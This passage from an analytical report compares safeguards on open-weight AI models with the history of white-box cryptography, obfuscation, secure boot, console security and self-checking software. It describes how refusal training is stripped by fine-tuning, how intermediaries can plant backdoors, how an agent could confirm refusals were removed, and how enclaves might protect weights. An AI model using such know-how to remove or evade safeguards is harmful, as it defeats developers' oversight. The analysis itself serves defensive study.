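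Users must also trust whoever stripped the model. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes through many hands, any one person can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Stripping may also be incomplete. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A bad model would only annoy someone who wants rude stories, but a group planning a biological attack could poison its own members by following wrong advice from a stranger's model. Such a group might prefer to strip the model itself, in which case the difficulty of the first break matters again. It could also test a downloaded model on questions whose answers it already knows.

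Tracing is most likely to work before a full release, when a developer licenses the weights to a limited number of organisations. The darknet argument concerns works available to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and Biddle and colleagues excluded secrets that few people hold. A developer with 50 recipients can check who they are, take a deposit and give each one a fingerprinted copy. An employee who leaks the model then risks losing their job and being sued, and would need help from people at other organisations to find the fingerprint by comparing copies. Biddle and colleagues expected people to feel uneasy about sharing a file that might identify them, but doubted that fingerprints would be easy to use as evidence in court.

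One such leak happened in January 2024, when someone posted an unreleased language model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The watermark had not deterred the employee, and Mensch did not say whether it had helped to identify the source. He had little reason to be severe, since the model was old and Mistral had shared it quite freely. He left a comment suggesting that the person who posted the files might consider crediting Mistral, and did not demand that Hugging Face remove them.

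## The record of white-box cryptography and commercial obfuscators

Payment apps and film players often have to keep their secret keys in ordinary software, because their makers cannot count on every device having a secure element. White-box cryptography is encryption code meant to hide its key from someone who can watch and alter every step of its execution. Companies usually combine it with an obfuscator, which makes the rest of the program hard to understand. Researchers have attacked these products for more than twenty years and published many of the results.

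### Hiding a key in tables

Chow, Eisen and colleagues at Cloakware, a software-protection company, described one of the first designs in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002). They hoped for "a practical degree of protection" rather than a guarantee. Their example was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts data 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. A typical round combines each byte with secret data derived from the key, replaces the result according to a public table, and mixes the bytes together. An ordinary AES program has the key in memory, where anyone who pauses the program can find it.

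Chow and colleagues replaced the key with lookup tables. Once a developer has chosen a key, they can calculate in advance what each small step of the cipher will do to every possible input, and store the results. But a plain table would reveal the key. For example, a step might add a secret key to a number from 0 to 3, starting again at 0 after 3. If the key is 3, the table's entry for 0 is 3, so an attacker can find the key by looking up 0.

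The solution was to disguise each table's outputs with a random encoding and build the reverse of that encoding into the next table. Suppose the encoding replaces 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 2, 0, 3 and 1. The next step of the toy cipher is public and replaces 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3, 0 and 2.

| Input | True result of adding 3 | Output of the first stored table | Output of the second stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
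| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The encoding and its reverse cancel out, so the final results are correct, but the numbers in the "true result" column never appear in memory. The first stored table alone gives no information about the key, because any other key could have produced the same table with a different encoding.

An attacker can still find the key by using the two tables together. Given 0, the tables produce 2. The public step produces 2 only when it receives 3, so the key must be 3. Chow and colleagues made this harder by using many more tables. They could also encode the data entering and leaving the cipher, so that an attacker had no plain number to start from.

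In 2004 Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi got round these defences by treating all the tables for part of a round as a single unit, so that the encodings inside it cancelled out and only those on its inputs and outputs remained. Because the structure of an AES round is public, they could work out the remaining encodings and then the key. The attack takes at most about 2<sup>30</sup> (roughly a billion) steps, which a modern computer can do in a few minutes.

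### An attack that works without knowing the design

Researchers proposed other designs, which other researchers broke. Companies kept their own designs secret. Secrecy had some value, according to *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020), because an attacker first had to reverse-engineer the program and adapt known attacks on the structure of the tables to the unfamiliar design.

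In 2016 a team including Joppe Bos and Philippe Teuwen published differential computation analysis, which lets an attacker skip most of that work. It adapts the power analysis that Kocher and colleagues used on smart cards, recording the values a program calculates instead of the current a chip draws. The attacker collects these values with a monitoring tool, then looks for the key guess whose predictions best match them. Because the attacker can test each byte of the key separately, a 16-byte key takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

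The method works because random encodings often leave a trace of the original value. When the toy table's numbers are written in binary (00, 01, 10 and 11), the first digit of each disguised value is the opposite of the last digit of the true one. An attacker can look for such relationships without knowing the encoding. Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2017) emphasise in *White-Box Cryptography* that the attack requires neither knowledge of the tables nor laborious reverse engineering.

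The attack is also easier on software than on a chip, since the recordings contain no electrical noise. A smart card can hide its intermediate values by mixing them with fresh random numbers, but Bos and Michiels point out that someone who controls the computer can turn off the source of randomness.

Teuwen (2016), in *Hiding your White-Box Designs is Not Enough*, observed that companies were still selling white-box products based on unknown designs, although researchers had broken every published design. According to the slides for the talk, designers should forget about perfect security and make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, although the new, cheap attack has made this harder.

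Fine-tuning gives people who attack open-weight models a similar advantage, since they can often remove a safeguard without finding out how it works.

### The WhibOx contests

Since most companies would not reveal their designs, a group of cryptographers set up a contest in which designers could test their work anonymously. Designers submitted the source code of a working program with a hidden key, and anyone could download it and try to extract the key. Neither side had to explain its methods. The organisers held the first contest in 2017 and changed the task from AES encryption to ECDSA digital signatures in 2021.

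| Year | Task | Entries | Unbroken at the deadline | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 3 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 0 | No more than 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | 0 | Almost 5 days |

The scoring rewarded designs that lasted. According to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), a program earned one point on its first day, two on its second and so on, which after *n* days adds up to

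*n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2.

The winning entry lasted 28 days and scored 28 × 29 ÷ 2 = 406 points. An entry that lasted half as long would have scored only 105. Once a program was broken, its score fell back to zero at the same rate it had risen, but its designer kept the highest score it had reached. From 2019 the organisers also gave more points to small, fast programs, so scores from different years are not comparable.

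Goubin and colleagues counted 877 successful attacks on the 2017 entries and found that 86% of the entries had lasted less than a day. Differential computation analysis was enough to break most of the entries. *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates* (Treff, 2019) reports that the 13 entries that earned points came from ten designers. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg designed the winner, which only one team broke, after extensive reverse engineering.

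Biryukov and Udovenko also designed the three programs that survived the 2019 contest, but this result is less impressive than it looks because attackers had little time to break them. Two arrived just before submissions closed at the start of August and the third three days earlier, which left only about three weeks before WhibOx (2019) ended on 21 August. Goubin and colleagues broke all three soon afterwards.

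One of these programs seems to have run 256 versions of the encryption at the same time, nearly all of them with false keys. The input determined which version it used. Someone who couldn't tell which version was real would have needed 256², or about 65,000, times as many recordings for a standard attack. Goubin and colleagues identified the version in use by altering one version at a time until the final result changed. They then needed only 767 recordings to find seven of the key's 16 bytes. A variation on the attack gave them another eight, and they found the last by trying every possibility. They later showed that 15,000 recordings would have been enough even without first identifying the version in use.

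The protection also made the programs extremely slow. On a 2012 desktop computer, the fastest of the three took 0.052 seconds to encrypt 16 bytes, or about 300 bytes a second. The same computer could encrypt hundreds of millions of bytes a second with ordinary AES.

ECDSA is harder to protect because each signature uses a second secret number besides the key, and anyone who learns that number for one signature can calculate the key. In 2021 a team from the identity-technology company IDEMIA broke 92 of the 97 entries. The best attackers won $750, according to WhibOx (2021). In 2024 IDEMIA's team designed the entry that lasted longest, but a team mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security broke it and 45 others, according to the WhibOx (2024) scoreboard. WhibOx lists no later contest.

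These results may understate how well commercial products resist attack. The contestants had the source code and knew which cipher it contained, whereas someone attacking a payment app has only the finished program and must find the encryption code in it. But a criminal who could steal from thousands of accounts would have much more reason to persist than a contestant competing for a $750 prize.

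### Obfuscators and the people who undo them

Commercial obfuscators such as VMProtect and Themida translate parts of a program into custom instructions for a virtual machine, as Denuvo does for games. They can generate a different instruction set for each program, so an analyst who has worked out one set may have to start again with the next.

Mariano Ceccato and colleagues tested how well simpler forms of obfuscation slow people down. In five controlled experiments, published together in 2014, students from four universities tried to understand or alter small Java programs. Some students got ordinary decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from a finished program by a tool. Others got code with meaningless names in place of meaningful ones, or with added conditions that look uncertain but always have the same result. Obfuscation made the attacks harder, and replacing names worked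 better than adding conditions, although it is the less sophisticated technique. Because the participants were students and the programs were small, the results are a poor guide to how long an experienced cracker would need for a commercial product.

Automated tools can sometimes work out what obfuscated code does without reading it. In 2017 Tim Blazytko and colleagues published Syntia, which feeds numbers into a piece of obfuscated code, observes what comes out, and searches for a short formula that gives the same results. If two pages of confusing code always return the sum of two numbers, Syntia can replace them with an addition. It worked on more than 94% of the arithmetic instructions taken from the virtual machines of VMProtect and Themida, though an analyst still has to work out how the instructions fit together. The following year, Jonathan Salwan and colleagues automatically turned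 small virtualised programs back into code close in size to the original, but their method is much less suited to large programs with many possible paths.

An attacker may not need to understand the program or extract its key. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), which describes attacks on software that engineers use to exchange encrypted chip designs, warns that protection against key extraction may provide no security on its own. The attacker can copy the whole decryption routine and use it as a tool, which is called "code lifting". Similarly, someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can run it without understanding its weights.

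Widevine, Google's DRM system for streaming video, decrypts films in protected hardware on some devices, but its L3 version relies on software. In January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken L3 after a few evenings of work. He used a fault attack on its white-box AES, disturbing the calculation near the end and comparing the wrong outputs with the right ones to find the key. Many streaming services had already limited their losses by sending only lower-resolution video to L3 devices.

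### What AI has changed

By October 2026, AI had made some kinds of reverse engineering much faster. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported the closure of decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists reconstructed the source code of video games. Its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, wrote that reconstructing a moderately sized game used to take several people years, but that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra had sped this up so much that the site could no longer track which projects people were leading. Encounter added that good results still needed human guidance and code reviews, though anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a version that worked at a basic level. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reported that some other communities have also given up.

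The hobbyists on decomp.dev practised matching decompilation, which means trying to write source code that a compiler will turn into exactly the same bytes as the original game. This suits AI agents because they can check their own work. An agent writes a version of one function, compiles it, compares the result with the original, and uses the differences to improve its next attempt. Code that only looks plausible fails the test, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. Many agents can work at once because a large game has thousands of functions. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the sudden progress to this way of checking answers as well as to better AI, and gives examples ranging from *GoldenEye* and *Halo* to Photoshop and banking software.

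The work can still be expensive. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes spending three months using AI agents to reconstruct a popular shooting game with help from other enthusiasts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the functions in the game, *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009), now match the original byte for byte. Even at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost $50,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist, though a company that wants a competitor's code could easily afford it.

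Most of these programs are old, and their makers generally hadn't used the strongest obfuscators, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to understand ordinary software than of how hard it is to break white-box cryptography. But an attacker can also check attacks on the stronger protections automatically. To test a possible AES key, an agent only has to encrypt a message with it and compare the result with the protected program's output. To test a simplified version of obfuscated code, it can run both versions on thousands of inputs, although they may still differ on an input it didn't try. AI models are also good at suggesting sensible names for parts of a program, which weakens identifier renaming, the technique that worked best in Ceccato's experiments.

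Obfuscation doesn't help if the attacker never looks at the code. Koebler also reports that people are using AI to make "clean room" copies of small developers' games, which imitate what a game does without using its code.

How well an agent can check its work also matters for attacks on open-weight models. An agent can check whether it has removed refusal training by asking the model a few hundred harmful questions and counting the refusals. It is harder to check whether it has restored knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data. The agent can use published multiple-choice tests, but it can't tell from a computer whether a new laboratory procedure would work. AI is therefore likely to help attackers remove refusals sooner than it helps them make a filtered model reliably dangerous.

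### Why companies still buy protection

Goubin and colleagues give several reasons for using software instead of secure hardware. Not every device has the hardware, which is expensive to produce and update. Secure hardware also stays in use for a long time, so a weakness in it is hard to repair, whereas a company can replace an app much sooner.

Frequent replacement makes weak protection more useful. If a company changes both the key and the design of its white-box code every week, and an attacker has to start again each time, a design that lasts eight days is good enough. In the 2017 contest, however, only six designers produced an entry that lasted even seven days. The company also needs a supply of new designs different enough to make the attacker's earlier work useless. The developer of an open-weight model cannot force such a replacement.

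Companies can also limit what an attacker gains from each key. A bank's server can give a payment app temporary keys that are good for only a few purchases, instead of a permanent card key. A thief who extracts one has to use it quickly, for amounts the bank will accept. Splitting up an open-weight model this way would defeat the purpose of releasing it, because users need all the weights to run it.

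The bank's server also checks each payment, as it does with bank cards, so the app's protection only has to make fraud slow and awkward enough for these checks to work. A model on a private computer, however, can answer without a server's approval.

Some companies buy protection because a contract requires it. Film studios want streaming services to use approved DRM, and card networks set security requirements for payment apps. A streaming service without DRM could lose the right to show the films, so buying it can be worthwhile even if the service's engineers expect someone to break it. A customer or regulator could likewise insist that an open-weight model have tamper-resistant safeguards. That would give the developer a good reason to add them, but it wouldn't make them harder to remove.

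## Keeping a secret versus preventing modification

White-box cryptography is meant to hide a key, whereas refusal training is meant to keep a model behaving as it did at release. Security engineers call the first goal confidentiality, which means keeping information from being read, and the second integrity, which means preventing, or at least detecting, unauthorised change. A product can achieve one and fail completely at the other.

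### A bank card and a games console

A bank card has to keep its key secret. A thief who reads the key can make a working copy of the card, while the original looks and works as before. The bank can cancel the stolen key but can't make it secret again.

A games console has to run the manufacturer's software and refuse altered versions, such as one that plays pirated games. Publishing the whole program would not by itself get an altered version past the console's checks. If someone finds a way past them, the manufacturer can often repair the flaw, and consoles with the repair will refuse altered software again. But the checks work only if the attacker can't change whatever performs them.

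### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

Code signing lets a device detect changes to a program. The manufacturer puts the program through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number. The manufacturer signs this number with a private key that never leaves the company. The device calculates the hash again and uses the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, to confirm that it matches the signed one. The device does not need to keep anything secret to do this, but its owner may be able to delete the check, or replace the public key with their own and sign an altered program.

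Secure boot uses such checks from the moment a computer starts, with each program checking the next before running it. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes how this works on an ordinary PC. The built-in software compares each start-up program with a list of forbidden programs and signers, then with a list of permitted ones. It blocks any program that is on the forbidden list or on neither list. It also checks the bootloader, which usually checks the core of the operating system.

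On a PC, secure boot protects the owner from malware, so the owner controls it. According to the NSA, the goal is to run only start-up software "trusted by the system owner", who can change the keys. People who used the first Denuvo bypasses switched secure boot off. The BlackLotus malware used a flaw in a Windows bootloader to stop the later checks, but infected machines still showed secure boot as active.

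Remote attestation lets another computer find out what a machine is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a bank that refuses to deal with a computer unless it is known to be in a good state. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. As the customer's computer starts, each program records the hash of the next one where later programs can't alter the record.
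2. The bank's server sends a random number, so that the computer can't reuse an old answer.
3. A protected part of the computer signs the records and the random number with a key that the manufacturer put there.
4. The server checks that the key belongs to a genuine device, and compares the hashes with those of approved software.
5. The bank decides whether to go ahead.

The owner can still run any software, but should not be able to pass it off as other software. This protection fails if the owner extracts the signing key or alters the program that makes the first record. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who physically possesses a device can attack it in several ways, so a server may choose to trust only machines in secure places.

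Attestation also works only if the server can withhold something the user needs. A bank can refuse a payment, but someone with a complete AI model on their disk needs nothing more from its developer, so they have no reason to answer an attestation request.

### The Xbox One

In the slides for the talk *Hardening With Hardware*, Weston (2018) repeated an old rule that people lose control of a computer once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. A games console manufacturer has to treat the customer as the attacker, and Microsoft wanted to keep control of millions of consoles in customers' homes.

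Tony Chen led the development of security for the Xbox One, which Microsoft released in November 2013. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises his talk on the design. Manufacturers sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn their profit on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600, rather than to be impossible.

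The designers trusted only the main processor chip, whose circuits were too small to alter at a reasonable price. They assumed that the owner could connect equipment to any wire outside the chip and change anything on the disk or in memory. They had good reason to, because the original Xbox of 2001 had sent secret start-up code between two chips unencrypted, and simple custom hardware could record it.

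A small security processor on the Xbox One's main chip starts first, running code built permanently into the silicon. This code, the boot ROM, begins a chain of checks on everything that runs afterwards. 3mdeb reports that each key is available only at the stage that needs it and then disappears. The keys also change between software versions, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Someone who breaks one version therefore can't automatically decrypt or run later updates and games.

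Microsoft needed these keys because integrity checks alone do not stop piracy. An exact copy of a game has not been altered, so its signature is still valid. To prevent copying, the console also has to keep the game encrypted and hide the means of decrypting it.

In 2024 hobbyists took control of the part of the console that runs apps. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports that one of the attack's developers said it was not a jailbreak, because users could already control the same part in the console's developer mode. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app that the attack depended on. But hobbyists had also found ways to copy the contents of games off the console, as Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes. An update could prevent further copying, but it could not make the copied games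 secret again.

Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, said that nobody had cracked the Xbox One or Sony's PlayStation 4 for piracy in nearly six years. According to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*, the PlayStation 4 had already been broken by 2016, but the Xbox One was still secure in 2019.

In early 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he had broken the boot ROM of the original Xbox One by glitching its power supply. The work took between about 100,000 and several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. According to a news report quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026), the attack lets unsigned software run at every level and lets the attacker decrypt games. Microsoft can't repair the flaw because it can't change the boot ROM.

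The damage may still be small, because the attack works only on the original model, not on the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X, and each user has to solder a small computer to the console's circuit board. TechSpot adds that Microsoft has largely replaced the Xbox One with newer consoles. The protection lasted more than twelve years, which is longer than Microsoft needed to sell most of its games for the machine.

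But those twelve years probably reflect a weaker motive to attack the console as well as the strength of its design. Steil, in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, argued that the first Xbox used a single lock to keep out pirates, Linux users and people who wrote their own software, so all three groups had a reason to attack it. From 2016, Xbox One owners could install their own apps and emulators in developer mode, which, according to Kotaku, probably removed much of the motive for breaking the console. An AI developer could similarly offer approved researchers a model with fewer restrictions, so that fewer skilled people would want to remove the restrictions from the public one.

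### What the online service added

Microsoft could also check consoles from its own servers, which console owners did not control. Owners of the older Xbox 360, for example, had learned to modify it to play copied games, and in November 2009 Microsoft barred modified consoles from its online service, Xbox Live. The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009) reported that this affected "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members, of whom even 1% would have been over 200,000 people.

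Microsoft penalized owners of modified consoles by banning them from online play, without having to prevent the modification itself. The consoles still worked offline, but the ban coincided with the release of one of the year's most eagerly awaited multiplayer games. The digital-rights group EFF noted that large numbers of banned consoles soon appeared for sale on eBay and Craigslist.

The service also delivers fixes, which an owner can refuse to install. But because the Xbox One's keys change, an outdated console can't run software made for later versions. The developer of an open-weight model could reserve some online service for unmodified copies, but someone planning an attack would have little use for it.

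### Sorting safeguards by goal

The same distinction helps to explain why safeguards on AI models fail in different ways.

| Safeguard | Developer's goal | Attacker's method | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Preserve a behaviour | Change the weights until the model stops refusing | Integrity |
| Suppressing an ability | Hide information that is still in the weights | Recover the information | Confidentiality |
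| Filtering the training data | Keep the information out of the model | Supply it from elsewhere | Neither, because the model has nothing to hide or guard |

A model's refusals are protected from modification only if something checks the weights for changes before the model runs. A downloaded model has no such check. The user chooses the program that runs the model, and that program uses whatever weights are in the file. A developer could supply a program that checks the weights first, but the user could delete the check, as Stable Diffusion users deleted its content filter. Some developers try to build the check into the program or the model itself.

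A suppressed ability doesn't need a checker, but the developer has to keep it hidden against every future method of attack. If one person recovers it and publishes the result, the developer can't hide it again.

The table oversimplifies in several places. A refusal also keeps information hidden, and a jailbreak can reveal that information without changing the weights, so secrecy can fail even when the model's integrity is intact. Attackers usually recover a suppressed ability by fine-tuning, which does change the weights. A defence such as TAR is therefore meant to keep the model's knowledge hidden by making the model resistant to modification.

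Attackers can also restore a model's ability gradually, whereas an encryption key with one wrong byte is useless. A model that has recovered half of its knowledge of dangerous biology may already help a beginner, or may mislead them with mistakes. Testers may therefore disagree about when an attacker has restored the ability.

Filtering the training data is an imperfect third category too. The filter may miss some documents, and a model might work out a dangerous fact from several harmless ones. An attacker can also teach the model what it never learned, which is a modification the developer wants to prevent.

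### What a signature on a model proves

Developers can sign model files as they sign programs. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this. The developer hashes every file in the model, including its weights and settings, and signs the list of hashes. A user who downloads the model hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. If anyone has changed even one weight on the way, the hashes won't match.

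Signing a model is useful to a hospital that downloads it from a public site and worries that someone has added a backdoor. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That is true only if the user checks the signature and knows which signer to trust.

A signature does not restrict the user, who can skip the check or alter the model afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI expects people who fine-tune a model to sign the new version themselves. Someone who strips a model of its safeguards could do the same, and the signature would be valid, because it proves who published the file, not that the model refuses harmful requests. It could help a criminal group confirm that its stripped model came from a hobbyist it trusts and that nobody had tampered with it since.

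Signatures can also cover claims about a model, such as its score on a particular test. A company could then reject any model without a safety result signed by a laboratory it trusts. But people who want a dangerous model would not adopt such a rule.

### Encrypted weights in secure hardware

To enforce restrictions on users, a developer would need a checker inside the users' computers that the users could not control. This is an old idea. A University of Arizona lecture describes processors with a built-in key, so that a program encrypted for one processor can run only on that processor. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that uses attestation to hide an AI model from the customers who buy its devices.

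A developer could release a language model in a similar way. Anyone could download the encrypted weights, but they would need a computer with an enclave to use them. The enclave would attest to the developer's server that it was genuine and was running the approved program. The server would then send the enclave a key, and the enclave would decrypt the weights and give the user only the model's answers.

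This would restore much of the control that a developer loses by publishing weights. The server could refuse suspicious customers, and if keys expired regularly, the developer could withdraw a faulty version. The approved program could include filters that users can't remove. Users would still run the model on their own machines, so they wouldn't have to send private documents to the developer. Cheng and colleagues consider permission in advance especially important where a single harmful answer could do damage that money couldn't compensate for.

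However, the result would no longer be an open-weight model, and Cheng and colleagues call it "open-access". Users couldn't examine the weights, compress them for a home computer or merge them with another model, and they could fine-tune them only in ways the approved program allowed. They would need compatible hardware, and the model would stop working if the developer closed the server and the keys expired. Outside researchers would also find it harder to test the model. Qi and colleagues found TAR's weaknesses because they could download it and attack it.

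The protection would depend on the chip's manufacturer and on the enclave resisting attacks by the chip's owner. Researchers broke several enclaves in 2025 with less than $1,000 of equipment. The developer would also have to limit how many questions each user could ask, because a user could build a copy of the model from enough of its answers.

A successful attack on the enclave would be worse than the attack on the Xbox One. Each Xbox owner has to solder their own console, but the first person to decrypt a model could publish the weights for everyone. The attacker would also gain much more. At $3 per processor-hour, a model that took as many processor-hours to train as the larger gpt-oss would cost about $6.3 million, more than 10,000 times the $600 that Microsoft wanted an attack to cost.

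Developers could avoid relying on secure hardware by using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But Cheng and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1,000 times as much computation, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours.

Encrypted weights are more promising for a limited release to organisations the developer knows, such as hospitals with their own guarded data centres. An attacker would need to get into the building as well as the enclave. But such a release would be more like renting out a closed model than publishing an open one.

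## Programs that check themselves and models built to fail when altered

Developers who can't rely on secure hardware can try to build tamper checks into the product. Software companies have long sold programs that examine their own code as they run and fail if someone has altered it. AI researchers are now trying to build models that similarly lose their general abilities when someone trains them to be harmful.

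### Guards that check one another

Chang and Atallah pointed out in *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (2001) that even a long, well-hidden check of a serial number usually ends in a single instruction that grants or denies access, so a cracker only has to replace that instruction.

*Tamper Resistant Software* (Aucsmith, 1996) proposed protecting a program with segments of code that decrypt themselves as they run, differ in every installation and check one another. Constant decryption is slow, so the method is impractical for large amounts of code. Chang and Atallah instead scattered many small "guards" throughout the program. A typical guard calculates a checksum, a number that depends on every instruction in a piece of code, and compares it with the correct value.

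Instructions are stored as numbers, so the simplest checksum is their total. Suppose a licence check consists of the numbers 12, 30, 25 and 33, which add up to 100. If a cracker changes the 30 to 10, the total becomes 80, which doesn't match the 100 stored in guard A. The cracker can change that 100 to 80, but this changes the total of guard A's own code, which guard B checks. Guard C checks guard B in the same way. If guard A also checks guard C, the guards form a circle, and the cracker has to disable all three at the same time.

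The circle also makes things awkward for the developer, because each guard contains the correct total for another guard, so filling in one total changes the next. One solution is to decide in advance that every piece of code will add up to 100, and to leave a spare number in each. If the rest of guard A adds up to 71, the developer sets its spare number to 29. A cracker could use the same method to hide a change that lowers the licence check's total by 20, by raising its last number from 33 to 53. Guards therefore need to check overlapping pieces. A guard that adds up only the first three numbers of the licence check would get 47 instead of the correct 67.

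A guard doesn't need an obvious instruction to stop the program when a total is wrong. In one of Chang and Atallah's examples, the guard changes a number that the program needs in order to keep running:

new value = old value − expected total + actual total.

If nobody has altered the code, the expected and actual totals cancel out. If the actual total has fallen from 100 to 80, the number ends up 20 too low, and the program will probably crash. Other guards repair altered code by copying a clean version over it before it runs.

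Chang and Atallah fitted 25, 70 and 144 guards into three ordinary programs without making the files larger. The guards slowed the programs by up to 32% when they ran every time the program reached them, but by less than 5% when each guard ran only once. Chang and Atallah aimed to protect a new product long enough to sell a good number of copies. Bill Horne and colleagues also proposed a network of overlapping checks, called testers, in 2001. Parts of the program could depend on the testers' results, so a cracker who deleted a tester would break something else.

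### One attack on every checksum

All these guards read the program's code and assume that the processor is running the same code. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, showed that this assumption can be false. If *D*(*x*) is what a program gets when it reads memory address *x* as data, and *I*(*x*) is what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from the same address, then checksums work only if

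*D*(*x*) = *I*(*x*).

Many processors handle requests to read data separately from requests to fetch instructions, partly for speed, and the operating system can influence where in physical memory each one goes. Crackers control the operating system on their own computers. Wurster and colleagues modified an operating system so that the guards read an untouched copy of the program while the processor ran an altered copy.

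Every guard then calculated the correct total, regardless of how many there were or how they overlapped. The attacker didn't have to find or understand any of them, and the program still ran at almost full speed. The same tool worked on any program that relied on this kind of check, so giving each customer a different arrangement of guards would not have helped. The first version of the attack worked on only some processors, but the same team extended it to most general-purpose ones in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005). The later hypervisor bypasses of Denuvo had a similar advantage because they also ran beneath the protected program.

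Other researchers responded within months. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Software Tamper Resistance Paper Appeared at ACSAC 2005* (2005) describes how Jonathon Giffin, Mihai Christodorescu and Louis Kruger used programs that modify themselves. The program changes one of its own instructions and then runs it. If the change went into one copy of the code and the processor is running another, the old instruction runs, which reveals the attack. This test added less than a microsecond to each checksum, but it could not detect an attacker who simulated the whole processor in software or used special hardware.

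Wurster and colleagues also expected their attack to fail against programs that check the results of their calculations instead of their code, but such checks were hard to add to existing programs or made them much slower. Meanwhile, attackers got better at finding guards. Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues, in *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, describe a tool that follows data through a running program to find where the program checks its own code.

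### Failing later and somewhere else

If a program crashes the moment a guard detects a change, a cracker can trace the crash back to the guard. Tan, Chen and Jakubowski argued in *Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software* (2006) that many commercial products had failed for this reason. Developers had worked hard on detecting tampering but had hardly thought about how the program should respond to it.

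Their solution was to plant something that looks like an ordinary programming mistake. Many programs contain pointers, which are stored memory addresses that the program uses to find things. When a guard detects tampering, it replaces one of these addresses with a useless one. The program crashes only later, when another part of it tries to use the address. The cracker sees the crash but not its cause, and has to search for it as a programmer would search for a difficult bug, but without the source code.

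To choose where to plant these faults, a tool recorded a normal run of the program, measured the usual time between its functions, and rejected any function too close to where the program would crash. It also rejected any function that would still be waiting to finish at that point, because a debugger lists those. Tan and colleagues tried this on Winboard, a chess program with 27,000 lines of code. The program crashed up to several seconds and about 10,000 function calls after the sabotage.

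To delay the failure by more than a few seconds, Tan and colleagues suggested hiding the fault in a function that users need only about once an hour. Longer delays slow down trial and error. A cracker who needs 20 attempts can finish in minutes if each failure appears within seconds, but needs almost three weeks if each takes a day, unless they test several altered copies at the same time. A program can also get gradually worse instead of crashing. Tan and colleagues mention a game in which the player's aim and movements become more and more erratic.

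Such faults are also hard to tell from real bugs when an honest customer sets them off. *Tamper-Tolerant Software* mentions accidental triggering as a reason to make programs correct malicious changes and keep running.

### How Spyro held out for two months

Insomniac Games used both checksums and delayed failure in *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, a PlayStation game released in 2000. Its previous Spyro game had good copy protection, but pirates broke it in little more than a week. Dodd, the programmer responsible for the new protection, assumed that crackers would succeed eventually and tried only to slow them down (Dodd 2001, *Keeping the Pirates at Bay*). About half of the previous game's sales up to December 2000 had come in its first two months.

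The check for an original disc needed the disc drive to itself for about ten seconds, so Dodd could run it only once, at the start. He added checksums that examined the game in memory and mixed them into the ordinary code. Several checksums covered each section, with different starting points and intervals, and Dodd inserted spare numbers to make their totals come out as he wanted. The game loaded its code in sections, and if one section detected a change, it altered shared data so that every later check would also fail.

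Dodd expected crackers to play a game only until they got past the protection they knew about. So the game seemed to work after they removed the disc check, but it took away eggs and gems that players had collected and would need later. The European version sometimes switched languages at random, and a fairy who normally gave advice told some players that they had a modified game. Pirates released several cracks that didn't work. People wasted discs on them and blamed one another, and those who hadn't played far enough to see the problem insisted that a crack was fine.

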